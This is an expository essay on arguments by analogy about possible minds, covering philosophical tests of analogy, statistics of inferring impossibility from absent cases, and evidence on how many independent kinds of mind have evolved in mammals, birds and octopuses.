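# Arguments by analogy about minds unlike human minds, and what they can show about artificial intelligence

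## What these arguments claim and how an analogy works

People have few artificial minds to study, so when they ask what such minds could be or do, they often reason from things they know better, such as human beings, animals, existing machines, birds and aeroplanes. This is arguing by analogy, which means observing that a well-known thing and a less known one are alike in some ways and concluding that they are also alike in another. In his *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that we nearly always cope with what we do not understand by "pretending that each alien thing we see resembles something we already know".

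Such reasoning can be used to argue either that machines can do something or that they cannot. For example, someone might argue that no machine can be creative because no known machine is, a type of argument that Alan Turing was already answering in 1950. Someone else might argue that machines can fly because birds do. Both arguments use familiar cases to draw a conclusion about machines that nobody had built when the argument was made. To judge either one, a reader needs to know which machines the conclusion covers and what "can" means in it.

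### The space of possible minds

The full range of minds that could exist, whether or not they ever do, is usually called "the space of possible minds." The name comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, who published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, took up the phrase in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018). He included biological minds on Earth, extraterrestrial intelligences, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every form of AI that people might build.

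According to the summary in Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman rejected both a simple division between things with minds and things without, and a smooth scale from one to the other. He expected many breaks in the space of possible minds. He wanted researchers to survey what different behaving systems can do, then explain the findings by the virtual machines inside them (a virtual machine is, roughly, a working system made of running software, as distinct from the hardware underneath). Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, more definitely describes a mind as any program that would show intelligence if it ran in a suitable body or simulated environment. This makes the space easier to treat mathematically, but it assumes that a program could reproduce any mind. Yampolskiy takes that assumption to follow from materialism, but not every philosopher would grant it.

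Shanahan asks whether properties that go together in humans have to go together elsewhere. People are aware of their surroundings, have emotions and can suffer, but Shanahan thinks that engineers might build an AI that has the awareness without the other two. If so, any argument that starts from human beings faces a difficulty, because it is hard to tell from people alone which of their properties depend on each other and which merely occur together.

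In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan applied the phrase to conversational agents based on large language models. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text and usually train them further on tasks and human ratings. The agents run on physical computers but have no body with which to act in the world, and Shanahan places them in a little-explored part of the space.

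How much an AI system differs from a human mind depends on which features are compared. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) separates several things that writers mean when they call an AI alien. Some mean its origin and its uneven abilities, which are above human level on some tasks and different in kind on others. Some mean that it produces scientific hypotheses that people would be unlikely to find but can understand and test once they are written down. A system can be very alien in one of these ways and quite ordinary in another, so the claim that it is "unlike us" supports no conclusion until the writer specifies how it differs.

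Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) have begun to map parts of the space. *Cognition spaces* contains three maps: one of cognition without a nervous system, one of brains and artificial agents, and one of humans combined with AI. The first map places bacteria, slime moulds, organoids (small organ-like structures that biologists grow from cells) and other systems by their spatial complexity, their computational complexity and the part that development plays in them. Known systems cluster, and large regions are empty. Solé and colleagues attribute the gaps to evolutionary history, physical constraints and the limits of design. They interpret the empty regions of the first map as forms of cognition that neither evolution nor engineers have produced, rather than as impossible forms. They positioned the systems relative to one another, without a scale of distance, so the size of a gap doesn't show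 how much is missing. Their list of causes is still useful, because a region that is empty for physical reasons will stay empty, while one that evolution happened to miss may not.

### Four senses of "possible"

The word "possible" can stand for at least four claims, and people in disputes about AI often take one for another.

- A mind is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. This excludes more than one might expect. Yampolskiy points to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, according to which no program can examine every other program and decide correctly whether it has some given non-trivial behaviour. If being a mind is a matter of behaviour in this sense, no program can sort all programs into minds and non-minds without error.
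- A mind is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. A mind with infinite computing power could search any list of candidate answers, however long, in no time. Nothing in that description is contradictory, but no physical machine fits it.
- A mind is buildable if people could make it with the knowledge, materials and money of some period. A claim of this kind needs a date. The laws of physics were the same in 1850 and in 1950, and only in 1950 could engineers build an electronic computer.
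- A mind is likely to be built if somebody will probably make it, which depends further on cost, on law and on whether anybody wants it.

If people have built something, then it can be built, physics allows it, and its description is consistent. But if nobody has built something, that is only weak evidence that nobody could, and even weaker evidence that physics forbids it.

One survey illustrates how far apart these senses lie. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists in early 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The central estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, 73% that someone will ever create one, 50% that this happens by 2050 and 20% that it happens by 2030. These estimates concern different claims, so a writer who cites the 90% may not disagree with one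 who cites the 20%. The respondents considered brain simulations the type most likely to support experience in principle, but expected the first actual case to come from machine learning. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they think people who find such minds plausible or important were probably over-represented. That bias may inflate all the estimates, but it does less to explain the differences among them, since the same people answered all the questions.

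### Universal and existential claims

Conclusions also differ in how many minds they cover. A universal claim is that all minds, or none, have a certain property. An existential claim is that at least one possible mind has it. "No machine can be creative" is universal because it covers every possible machine, including those nobody has thought of. "Some machine can be creative" is existential, and it is the negation of the universal claim.

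A single creative machine would prove the existential claim and refute the universal one. To prove the universal claim, one would have to inspect every possible machine, which nobody can do, or find a reason that applies to all of them. For example, the conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, so an engineer can reject a design for one without examining it. The creativity argument gives no such reason and relies only on the record of machines so far.

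Enthusiasts and sceptics need the same kind of support for their universal claims, whether the claim is "every sufficiently intelligent machine will seek power" or "no machine can be creative". Existential claims are easier to defend because their defenders commit to less. Someone who shows that one possible mind would be kind, or dangerous, has not shown that such minds are common or that anyone will build one. Much of what people want to know falls between universal and existential claims, and concerns most minds or the minds that companies will probably make. Supporting claims about these requires some idea of proportions or probabilities, which neither a single example nor the lack of a counterexample supplies.

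The bird argument concludes only that at least one heavier-than-air machine could fly, so it needs little support. But a bird proves that something heavier than air can fly, and a bird is not a machine, so anyone making the argument still has to justify the step from birds to machines.

### From source to target

That step is where the analogy comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the general form, which one can follow in five steps:

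1. Choose a source, the well-known thing, and a target, the less known thing that the conclusion is about.
2. List the properties that source and target are known to share. The economist John Maynard Keynes named this list the positive analogy.
3. List the known differences, or negative analogy.
4. Pick a further property that the source has and that nobody has yet established or excluded in the target.
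5. Infer that the target plausibly has this property too, or one like it.

The philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way in 1785. Like the Earth, other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Since the Earth supports life, Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that the others do too. Later readers disagreed about how good the argument is. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because its conclusion is so modest. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew almost nothing relevant to whether the other planets could support life.

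Part of that disagreement comes from the word "plausibly", which can mean either that the conclusion has become more probable or only that it deserves investigation. Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds a little probability. An argument can show that an idea deserves investigation without giving any grounds for a forecast.

We can't judge an analogy by counting the similarities and subtracting the differences, because a real similarity that has no bearing on the conclusion should add nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. For instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so too.

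### Tests of strength

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a better test in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, the question of whether there are humans on the Moon. The Earth and the Moon are both spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. Hesse arranged such facts in two columns, one for the source (the Earth) and one for the target (the Moon). She called the similarities and differences between the columns horizontal relations, and the connections within a column, such as the one between having air and having people, vertical relations.

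Hesse then set three requirements. The source and target must share observable properties. In the source, causal relations must connect those shared properties to the property being inferred. Finally, the target must not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. The Moon fails the third requirement because it lacks the air people need, however many other properties it shares with the Earth.

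Her demand for a causal relation is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of the light and the crooked path. Points attracted the electrical fluid, so he predicted that they would also attract lightning, and he asked for an experiment. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to points, only a strong correlation. In mathematics, the connection is a proof and involves no causes.

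In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner explained how people understand analogies by distinguishing attributes, which belong to one object, from relations, which hold between objects. A battery is like a reservoir because each stores energy and releases it to drive something else, even though they differ in size, shape and colour. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they infer that electrons revolve around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, but not that the nucleus is yellow. They also carry over only some relations. They infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electron but not that it is hotter, because mass is part of a connected system with force, distance and orbit, and temperature is not. Gentner's systematicity principle states that people prefer to carry over properties that belong to such a system.

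Experiments support this as a description of what people do, but it can mislead as a test of whether an inference is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of arguing that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is freezing, like Antarctica, so it is a more systematic match than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold hinders life, so the warmer Mars is the better candidate despite being the poorer match. Judging the inference therefore requires knowing whether a shared factor makes the conclusion more or less likely.

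The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford entry, sets two conditions for a good argument by analogy. The first, which he calls prior association, is that the source must show a clear connection between the shared properties and the property to be inferred. The second, potential for generalization, is that there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. The connection may be causal, statistical or logical, and it determines which similarities and differences count. Suppose a mathematician knows that a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and guesses that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but the only differences that matter here are those that affect a step in the proof about rectangles.

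### A van and a lorry

An invented example illustrates the tests. A van has climbed a long hill with a 10% slope at 60 km/h, but nobody has yet driven the lorry up it.

| | Van (source) | Lorry (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | red | red |
| Mass | 2,000 kg | 20,000 kg |
| Power at the wheels | 40 kW | 400 kW |
| Power per kilogram | 20 W | 20 W |
| Speed up the hill | 60 km/h | ? |

Someone might argue that the lorry will also manage 60 km/h because both vehicles are red. The shared colour meets Hesse's first requirement because it is observable, but fails her second because it has no causal relation to speed. Gentner would class it as an attribute, which people drop when they interpret an analogy. Bartha would assess the argument no further, because it gives no prior association between colour and speed. Adding that both vehicles have the same badge and the same number of mirrors would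 not help. Colour could become relevant only through some further fact, for instance if the owner used red paint for every vehicle with a strong engine.

Now take power per kilogram. To raise a mass *m* up a slope of angle θ at speed *v*, against gravity *g*, an engine must supply the power *P* = *m g v* sin θ. Dividing by the mass gives

*v* = (*P*/*m*) / (*g* sin θ).

With 20 W per kilogram and a 10% slope, the result is about 20.5 metres per second, or 74 km/h. The van is slower than this because of air and tyre resistance. The formula uses only the ratio of power to mass, so the tenfold difference in weight, the largest difference in the table, does not weaken the analogy. Resistance takes a somewhat different share of the lorry's power, so the sound conclusion is "roughly 60 km/h". Engineers reason in a similar way when they test a scale model of an aeroplane in a wind tunnel to infer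 how the full-size one will behave, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

One further fact can still defeat the inference, such as wet ice on the hill on the day of the lorry's trip. On a 10% slope, if the coefficient of friction is below 0.1, the wheels spin and the lorry can't climb, even when the engine drives all the wheels. Power per kilogram still matches, but it no longer determines the lorry's speed.

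The physics of hills makes this analogy easy to assess. The philosopher John Norton argues more generally that no universal rule of analogy exists, and that particular facts about the subject warrant each good inference. His example is Galileo, who saw points of light on the dark side of the line between day and night on the Moon and concluded that the Moon has mountains. The inference is warranted because light and shadow work the same way on the Moon as on Earth, where sunlight also catches mountain tops. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that Norton's account gives little guidance when nobody knows what underlying features the source and target share. This is very often the case in arguments about minds.

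People are also not good at thinking of the right source for an analogy. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to argue persuasively about a new situation that was analogous to one in a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the two situations looked alike on the surface, but 30% did when only the underlying relations matched. Experts do better in their own field, but artificial minds are such a new field that the first comparison that comes to mind may well rest more on surface resemblance than on underlying relations.

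The same tests apply to the creativity argument. Its source is the machines people have built so far, its target is every other possible machine, and their shared property is being machines. The argument lacks a vertical relation, meaning a reason why being a machine, rather than being one of these particular machines, should prevent creativity.

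## Why a few known cases cannot show that other designs are impossible

People who argue that machines can never do something often generalise from the machines they have seen. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered a group of such claims under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". People who make these claims grant that machines can do everything engineers have shown so far, but say that nobody will ever make one that does X. Turing's examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

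Turing noted that people usually offered no support for these claims. He suspected that they were using "scientific induction", inferring a general rule from observed cases. An adult in 1950 had seen thousands of machines. They were ugly, each had a very limited purpose and was useless for even a slightly different one, and each could do very few things. Turing wrote that the observer naturally concluded that these were "necessary properties of machines in general".

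He also attributed many of the limits to the very small storage of most machines. A machine that can hold little information can behave in only a limited number of ways. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare. The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits, and he expected machines with about a billion within fifty years. The observers had described their machines correctly, but had seen only ones with small stores. Machines now do several of the things on his list, including learning from experience.

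Turing compared the observers to English children, most of whom decide "that everybody speaks English, and that it is silly to learn French". The children have met plenty of people, but only in one country. He thought induction is reliable only when it draws on "a very large part of space-time".

Turing made a related point about Ada Lovelace's 1842 claim that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything". He agreed that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to believe that it could, but this didn't show that it couldn't. The engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate any digital computer. So if some digital computer can originate something, a large and fast enough version of Babbage's engine could too.

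### What zero cases can rule out

How much had the thousands of machines shown? Statisticians have a simple way to start on this. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all designs has property X, and that somebody draws *n* designs independently and at random. Each draw misses X with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

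*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the true fraction were any higher than this, a run of *n* misses would happen less than 5% of the time. So after such a run, we can say with 95% confidence that the fraction is no higher.

| Independent cases, none with X | Highest fraction with X (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After three cases without X, most designs could still have it. For more than about thirty cases, all without X, 3/*n* is a good approximation to the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of designs that have X, where *n* is the number of cases.

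Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. One of their examples is cisplatin, a cancer drug that at some doses permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and all keep their hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. This may justify a larger trial, but it doesn't show that the treatment protects everyone. Carter and Woolson also warn against concluding from a few patients that a treatment is harmless.

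The same arithmetic applies when every known case has a property. If three independently drawn minds all want to survive, up to 63% of the minds in that population may still lack the desire.

No finite number of cases brings the bound down to zero. About three million cases would bring it down to one in a million, and a kind of design that makes up one in a million of all designs is still possible. It may also be easy to find, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Almost every random arrangement of an aeroplane's parts would fail to fly, but someone who knows how to put the parts together can still build an aeroplane that flies.

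### Why related cases count for less

The bound assumes that the cases are independent, and known cases seldom are. Engineers copy earlier machines, and animals inherit most of their features from common ancestors. The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how closely two cases go together, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they always match. If every pair of cases has the same correlation, then *n* cases tell us as much about the average as

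*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number is the effective sample size.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper about drawing repeated answers from AI models, contains a short proof for properties that a case either has or lacks. If each case has X with probability *s*, the variance of one case is *s*(1 − *s*). The variance of the number of cases with X is the sum of the *n* individual variances and a covariance of ρ*s*(1 − *s*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, which comes to *ns*(1 − *s*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the observed fraction, *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*_eff. With independent cases it would be *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, so relatedness reduces the effective sample size from *n* to *n* divided by the expression in square brackets.

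As *n* grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.5, eight billion cases, roughly the number of people alive, are worth about two independent cases. The first ten are worth 1.8, and the rest add only 0.2. The 0.5 is only for illustration. The real correlation depends on the property, and it would be high for anything that nearly all people inherit from the same ancestors.

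Putting an effective sample size of two into the formula for zero cases gives a bound of 78%. This is only a rough guide, because the formula for effective sample size is about the spread of an average, and the chance that none of the eight billion has X depends on how they are related. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they all copy one ancestor or all develop independently, which makes the correlation 0.5. Even if each had a 90% chance of having X, there would be a 5% chance that none did, because half the time they all copy one ancestor, and one ancestor in ten lacks X.

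Biologists face this problem whenever they compare species. In *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, Ané (2008) calculated effective sample sizes for a trait that drifts at random along the branches of a family tree. For estimating the trait in the common ancestor, 49 mammal species gave about as much information as 6 independent ones, and 25 plant species about as much as 5.5. Adding species cannot raise the effective sample size above *kT*/*t*, where *k* is the number of branches leaving the common ancestor, *t* is the length of the shortest of them and *T* is the time from that ancestor to the present. In both trees, 15 well-chosen species gave almost as much information as the full set, and the best choices tended to come from lineages that split off early. These figures apply to only one question and one model of evolution, but they illustrate why adding a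 distant relative is usually more informative than adding another close one.

Separate makers don't guarantee independence either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine large language models from seven model families to decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even a much larger panel could not exceed the equivalent of about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Counting the seven families as seven independent cases would therefore greatly overestimate the evidence.

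### Which population the cases come from

Even a large, independent sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. Suppose an English child meets 10,000 people chosen at random from her county, and none of them speaks French. She can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of people in the county speak French. But she can't infer anything about how many people speak French in Paris, even if she meets another 10,000 people from her county.

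The machines of 1950 were likewise a sample of machines with little memory. Nobody can draw a random sample from all possible machines, because most of them don't exist and nobody has a list of them. However many built machines we examine, we need a separate reason to think that unbuilt ones are like them in whatever determines the trait in question before we can extend a conclusion to them. Hesse and Bartha require this kind of connection in any good analogy.

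### How much an absence can show

The lack of known cases can still be evidence. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) argues that absence of evidence is evidence of absence in many ordinary cases, despite the popular saying to the contrary. His argument uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of an observation.

Suppose that someone initially gives a probability *q* to the claim that design X is impossible. If it is impossible, it will certainly be absent from the known cases. If it is possible, there is some probability *d* that it would have turned up among them, and so a probability 1 − *d* that it would be absent anyway. After finding it absent, the probability that it is impossible becomes

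*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)).

We start with a 50% probability that X is impossible. If a possible X would have only a 5% chance of appearing among the known cases, its absence raises that probability to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 51%. If the chance is 90%, the result is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. The table shows results for some other starting points.

| Initial probability that X is impossible | If X would have appeared with probability 5% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
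|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 51% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Everyone in the table has observed the same absence of X, but they reach different conclusions because they began with different opinions or disagree about *d*. So before treating an absence as strong evidence, one should ask whether the process that produced the known cases would have produced X if X were possible.

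The number of cases matters because it affects *d*. If X occurs in one out of every thousand designs that a process makes, it has about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 independent draws and about a 90% chance in 2,300. But if the process never makes designs with X, *d* is zero for any number of draws, and the absence of X leaves the initial probability unchanged.

Stephens gives the example of a cabin in the snow. If there are no bear tracks around it, that is evidence that no bear has visited recently. But if a friend staying there always covers up bear tracks, the lack of tracks is no evidence. The same is true if nobody looked. Medical reviewers apply the same reasoning to side effects. When a trial reports none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

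Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the probabilistic view that an absence counts as evidence when researchers had a high expectation of finding something. Researchers who study the distant past seldom have such an expectation, yet Brewer thinks they are right to appeal to absences, because an absence gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The objection has less force against Stephens, who doesn't require a high expectation and holds that failing to observe something provides a little evidence even if the observation was unlikely in any case, as in the 5% column above. But Brewer's suggestion describes well how biologists have treated the famous absence of animals with wheels.

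### Animals without wheels and carts without wings

Imagine someone who knows a great deal about animals but has never seen a vehicle. Animals walk, crawl, swim and fly, but none of the more than one million known species travels on wheels of its own, so this person concludes that wheels are impossible. Someone else, who knows only carts, has never seen one leave the ground and concludes that nothing can fly.

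The animal expert has a large sample, but the species are related, and the sample contains only animals while the conclusion covers everything that could move. The biggest problem is the estimate of *d*. An observer who assumed that evolution would almost certainly have made wheels if they were possible might set *d* at 90%. A million species without wheels would then raise the observer's confidence that wheels are impossible, which is false, from 50% to 91%. With a *d* of 5%, the same species would raise it only to 51%.

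*d* is probably low for wheels on large animals. Evolution modifies existing designs, usually in many small steps, and natural selection tends to preserve a step only if it helps the organism. Half a wheel is unlikely to help an animal, but an engineer can keep working on a wheel that is useless until it is finished.

Growing a wheel would also be difficult. A wheel has to keep turning without ever winding back, so blood vessels and nerves can't run from the body into it. Muscles normally pull between two parts they are attached to, so they could drive a wheel only through some linkage. These difficulties don't make it strictly impossible for an animal to grow a wheel. It might, for example, use dead material such as the keratin in hair and nails, which needs no blood supply.

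Wheels are often of little use in nature. Rolling resistance can be five to eight times as high on medium to hard soil as on concrete, and ten to fifteen times as high on sand. After the Roman Empire collapsed and its roads decayed, people across much of the Middle East and North Africa gave up carts and carried goods by camel. A visitor at that time would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of carts that carts could not work.

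It is debatable how much the usefulness of wheels explains their absence in animals. In The Irish Times' *A natural challenge to human designs*, the biochemist William Reville discusses Steven Vogel's book comparing natural and human designs. Reville points out that rough ground can't explain the lack of propellers in water and air, where he thinks they would work at least as well as fins and wings. There is some reason to doubt this, since ship propellers are typically around 60% efficient, while a flexible foil that beats like a fish's tail can exceed 95%. But even if a propeller would benefit a fish, it would be hard to evolve in small steps, so *d* could be low whether or not Reville is right.

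Many bacteria swim by turning a corkscrew-like tail, the flagellum, with a rotary motor in the cell membrane. These parts appear to have come from older structures that did other jobs, which would explain how they could evolve even though a half-formed rotary motor would be useless. Bacteria are also small enough for nutrients to spread by diffusion, so a rotating part needs no blood vessels. An observer who looked only at animals large enough to see would have missed these bacteria and could have wrongly concluded that no living thing uses a rotating part to move.

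The Irish Times article gives other examples of human designs with no natural counterpart, often for reasons specific to organisms. Most engines that people build exploit a difference in temperature between their parts. The parts of an organism differ little in temperature, so muscles run on chemical energy instead. We can therefore infer a good deal about conditions inside animals from their lack of steam engines, but very little about what engineers can build.

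The person who knows only carts makes a similar mistake in concluding that nothing can fly. Cart makers working with wood and oxen would not have produced a flying vehicle even though the laws of physics allow one, so *d* was close to zero, and seeing another thousand carts would have made no difference. A single sparrow would have refuted this claim, just as a single cart would have refuted the claim about wheels. Evolution and cart making have different limitations, so each can produce things the other doesn't.

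Anyone arguing from brains to machines has to ask how many independent kinds of mind people have observed, and whether evolution would have produced the mind in question if it were possible. Evolution could only produce brains made of cells, through a long series of ancestors that could each survive and reproduce, but engineers have neither restriction.

### When the inference is sound

Failing to find something is strong evidence that it does not exist if the search would have found it. The strongest evidence comes from a complete search. For example, a computer can check every possible game of noughts and crosses and establish that the first player has no strategy that always wins. A nearly complete search can also be convincing. *Missing data as data* compares two cities in which nobody reports a burglary. In the first, 99% of people answered the question about burglary, and in the second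 only 10% did. If the answers are truthful, burglary must be rare or absent in the first city, but there may have been many burglaries among the people in the second who did not answer.

Searches through designs are harder to judge because nobody knows how many designs remain untried. A failed search deserves more weight if it varied the features that might matter and the searchers had what they needed to succeed. A thousand failures that share one cause, such as engines that are too heavy, may provide little more evidence than a single failure.

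The other sound basis for calling a design impossible is a limit that applies to every design, such as the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion machines. The speed of light is another such limit. The Apollo 10 crew travelled faster than anyone else has, at just under 40,000 km/h, which is about 1/27,000 of the speed of light. That record alone gives no reason to think that spacecraft can't go ten times as fast. We believe that none can reach the speed of light because the energy needed to accelerate any object with mass grows without limit as it approaches that speed, whatever its engine.

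Physicists also learned such laws from a finite number of observations, but they tested the conservation of energy on falling bodies, heat, electricity, chemical reactions and atomic nuclei, which differ from one another far more than the machines of 1950 did. A violation in any of these areas would probably have shown up, so *d* was high. The law also fits with the rest of physics, because it follows mathematically if the laws governing a system stay the same over time. The English children have no comparable support for their belief about French.

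Mathematicians can prove that some limits apply to every digital computer, including those nobody has built, without relying on a sample of known machines. Turing discussed one such limit under the heading "The Mathematical Objection". Any digital computer set up to answer yes-or-no questions, even one with unlimited storage, will answer some questions about the behaviour of machines wrongly or not at all. But a question that one machine cannot answer may be easy for another, and Turing pointed out that people had only asserted, without proof, that human minds are free of such limits. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that people can do something no machine can do would first have to prove this claim about human minds.

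## How many independent kinds of mind have been observed

The sample of known minds includes about eight billion living people and members of more than a million other animal species, but related cases carry less information than their number suggests. The sample's value as evidence therefore depends on how many times complex minds have arisen separately and what those minds still have in common.

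### People and their relatives

People differ in personality, skill and belief, but nearly all have the same major brain parts, in the same places, connected in much the same way. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the structure of neural responses was also partly the same from one person to the next.

Sexual reproduction helps keep the basic plan of the human brain uniform. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a mechanism that needs many genes working together usually lasts only if almost everyone carries all of them. Suppose a mechanism requires particular versions of ten genes, and half the population carries each version, independently of the others. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, and most of that person's children would lack the full set. People can therefore differ a good deal in single genes, and in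 quantities such as height, but complicated machinery has to be almost the same in everyone, so eight billion people provide close to one independent example of it.

Other species are related to us and to each other, which is why 49 mammal species counted as only about six independent ones for the trait that Ané studied. Some shared features are far older than mammals. According to *Bridging complexity through integrative systems neuroscience*, the electrical impulses that neurons use to communicate are more or less the same in a squid, a grasshopper, a mouse and a human. These four animals probably inherited the impulses from a common ancestor, so they should count as one independent case, not four, in an argument that minds need such impulses.

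### Birds and mammals

Birds are a better candidate for a second case. Some species rival monkeys and apes in intelligence, although the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Both groups depend on the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, for learning and thinking. In mammals, most of the pallium is neocortex, a sheet of neurons arranged in layers. Birds have no such sheet, and the neurons in their pallium form clusters instead.

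Despite this difference, sensory signals follow a similar route in birds and mammals. One population of neurons receives the signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, and passes them to a second population, which combines information. A third population sends the result out of the pallium. Birds and mammals count as one case of this circuit if their common ancestor already had it, and as two if each group evolved it separately.

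Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), tried to settle this by observing how the circuit forms in embryos. They injected chick embryos on different days with a chemical that cells take up when they copy their DNA. Neurons that formed soon after an injection kept it, so the team could work out when each part of the circuit had appeared. They compared the results with those from mice and geckos.

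Biologists have compared two regions of the bird brain to the neocortex. In one of them, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus are among the first to form, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before them. The mouse circuit grows from the dorsal (upper) part of the embryonic pallium, but this bird circuit grows from the ventral (lower) part, which in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas concerned with smell. Neurons in the other bird region form in a third order. Geckos have two circuits. The dorsal one forms in the mammalian order, and the ventral one forms in the same order as the first bird region.

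Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared gene activity in early-forming neurons, 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice. They combined equal numbers from each species and used software to group the cells by similarity. Excitatory neurons pass signals on, and inhibitory neurons dampen activity. Four of the six excitatory groups came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four inhibitory groups did. The excitatory neurons that form the circuit's main route had therefore diverged much more than the inhibitory neurons that regulate it.

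The team concluded that the circuits probably evolved separately and converged on a similar arrangement. This assumes that an inherited circuit would still develop the way it did in the ancestor. They can't rule out that the ancestor had the circuit and its descendants kept it while the way it develops changed, but they think convergence is the simpler explanation, partly because nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians.

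Two related studies make full independence less likely. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, recorded gene activity in 91,829 cells from the chicken pallium and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly all the inhibitory types had a clear counterpart in mice. The excitatory types had diverged substantially in most regions, but not in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Neurons in one bird region, the mesopallium, also resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* also found this match, using deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in each type of cell.

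The universities involved summarised the work differently. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025) reported separate origins, while Heidelberg University's *Complex Evolution* (2025) described a mixture of conservation, divergence and convergence. Heidelberg's description fits the cell data better. For the circuits behind complex cognition, birds and mammals count as more than one independent case but probably less than two.

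### The octopus

The octopus is a much more distant relative, since its last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. According to *Embryonic development of a centralised brain in coleoid cephalopods*, it has about 500 million neurons, more than any other invertebrate and about as many as a ferret has in its brain. Most of them are in the arms. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, point out that a severed arm continues to explore in complex ways, and that the movement areas of the central brain lack the body map found in mammals. Octopuses solve problems and use tools, but unlike the large-brained vertebrates, they live short and mostly solitary lives.

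How independently the octopus's mind evolved from ours depends on what our common ancestor was like. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* suggests that a centralised nervous system first arose in an ancestor we share with worms and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid). *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* cites some evidence that central nervous systems evolved separately in our branch of the animal kingdom and in theirs. Either way, that ancestor had nothing like an octopus's brain, so most of the later growth in brain size and ability happened separately.

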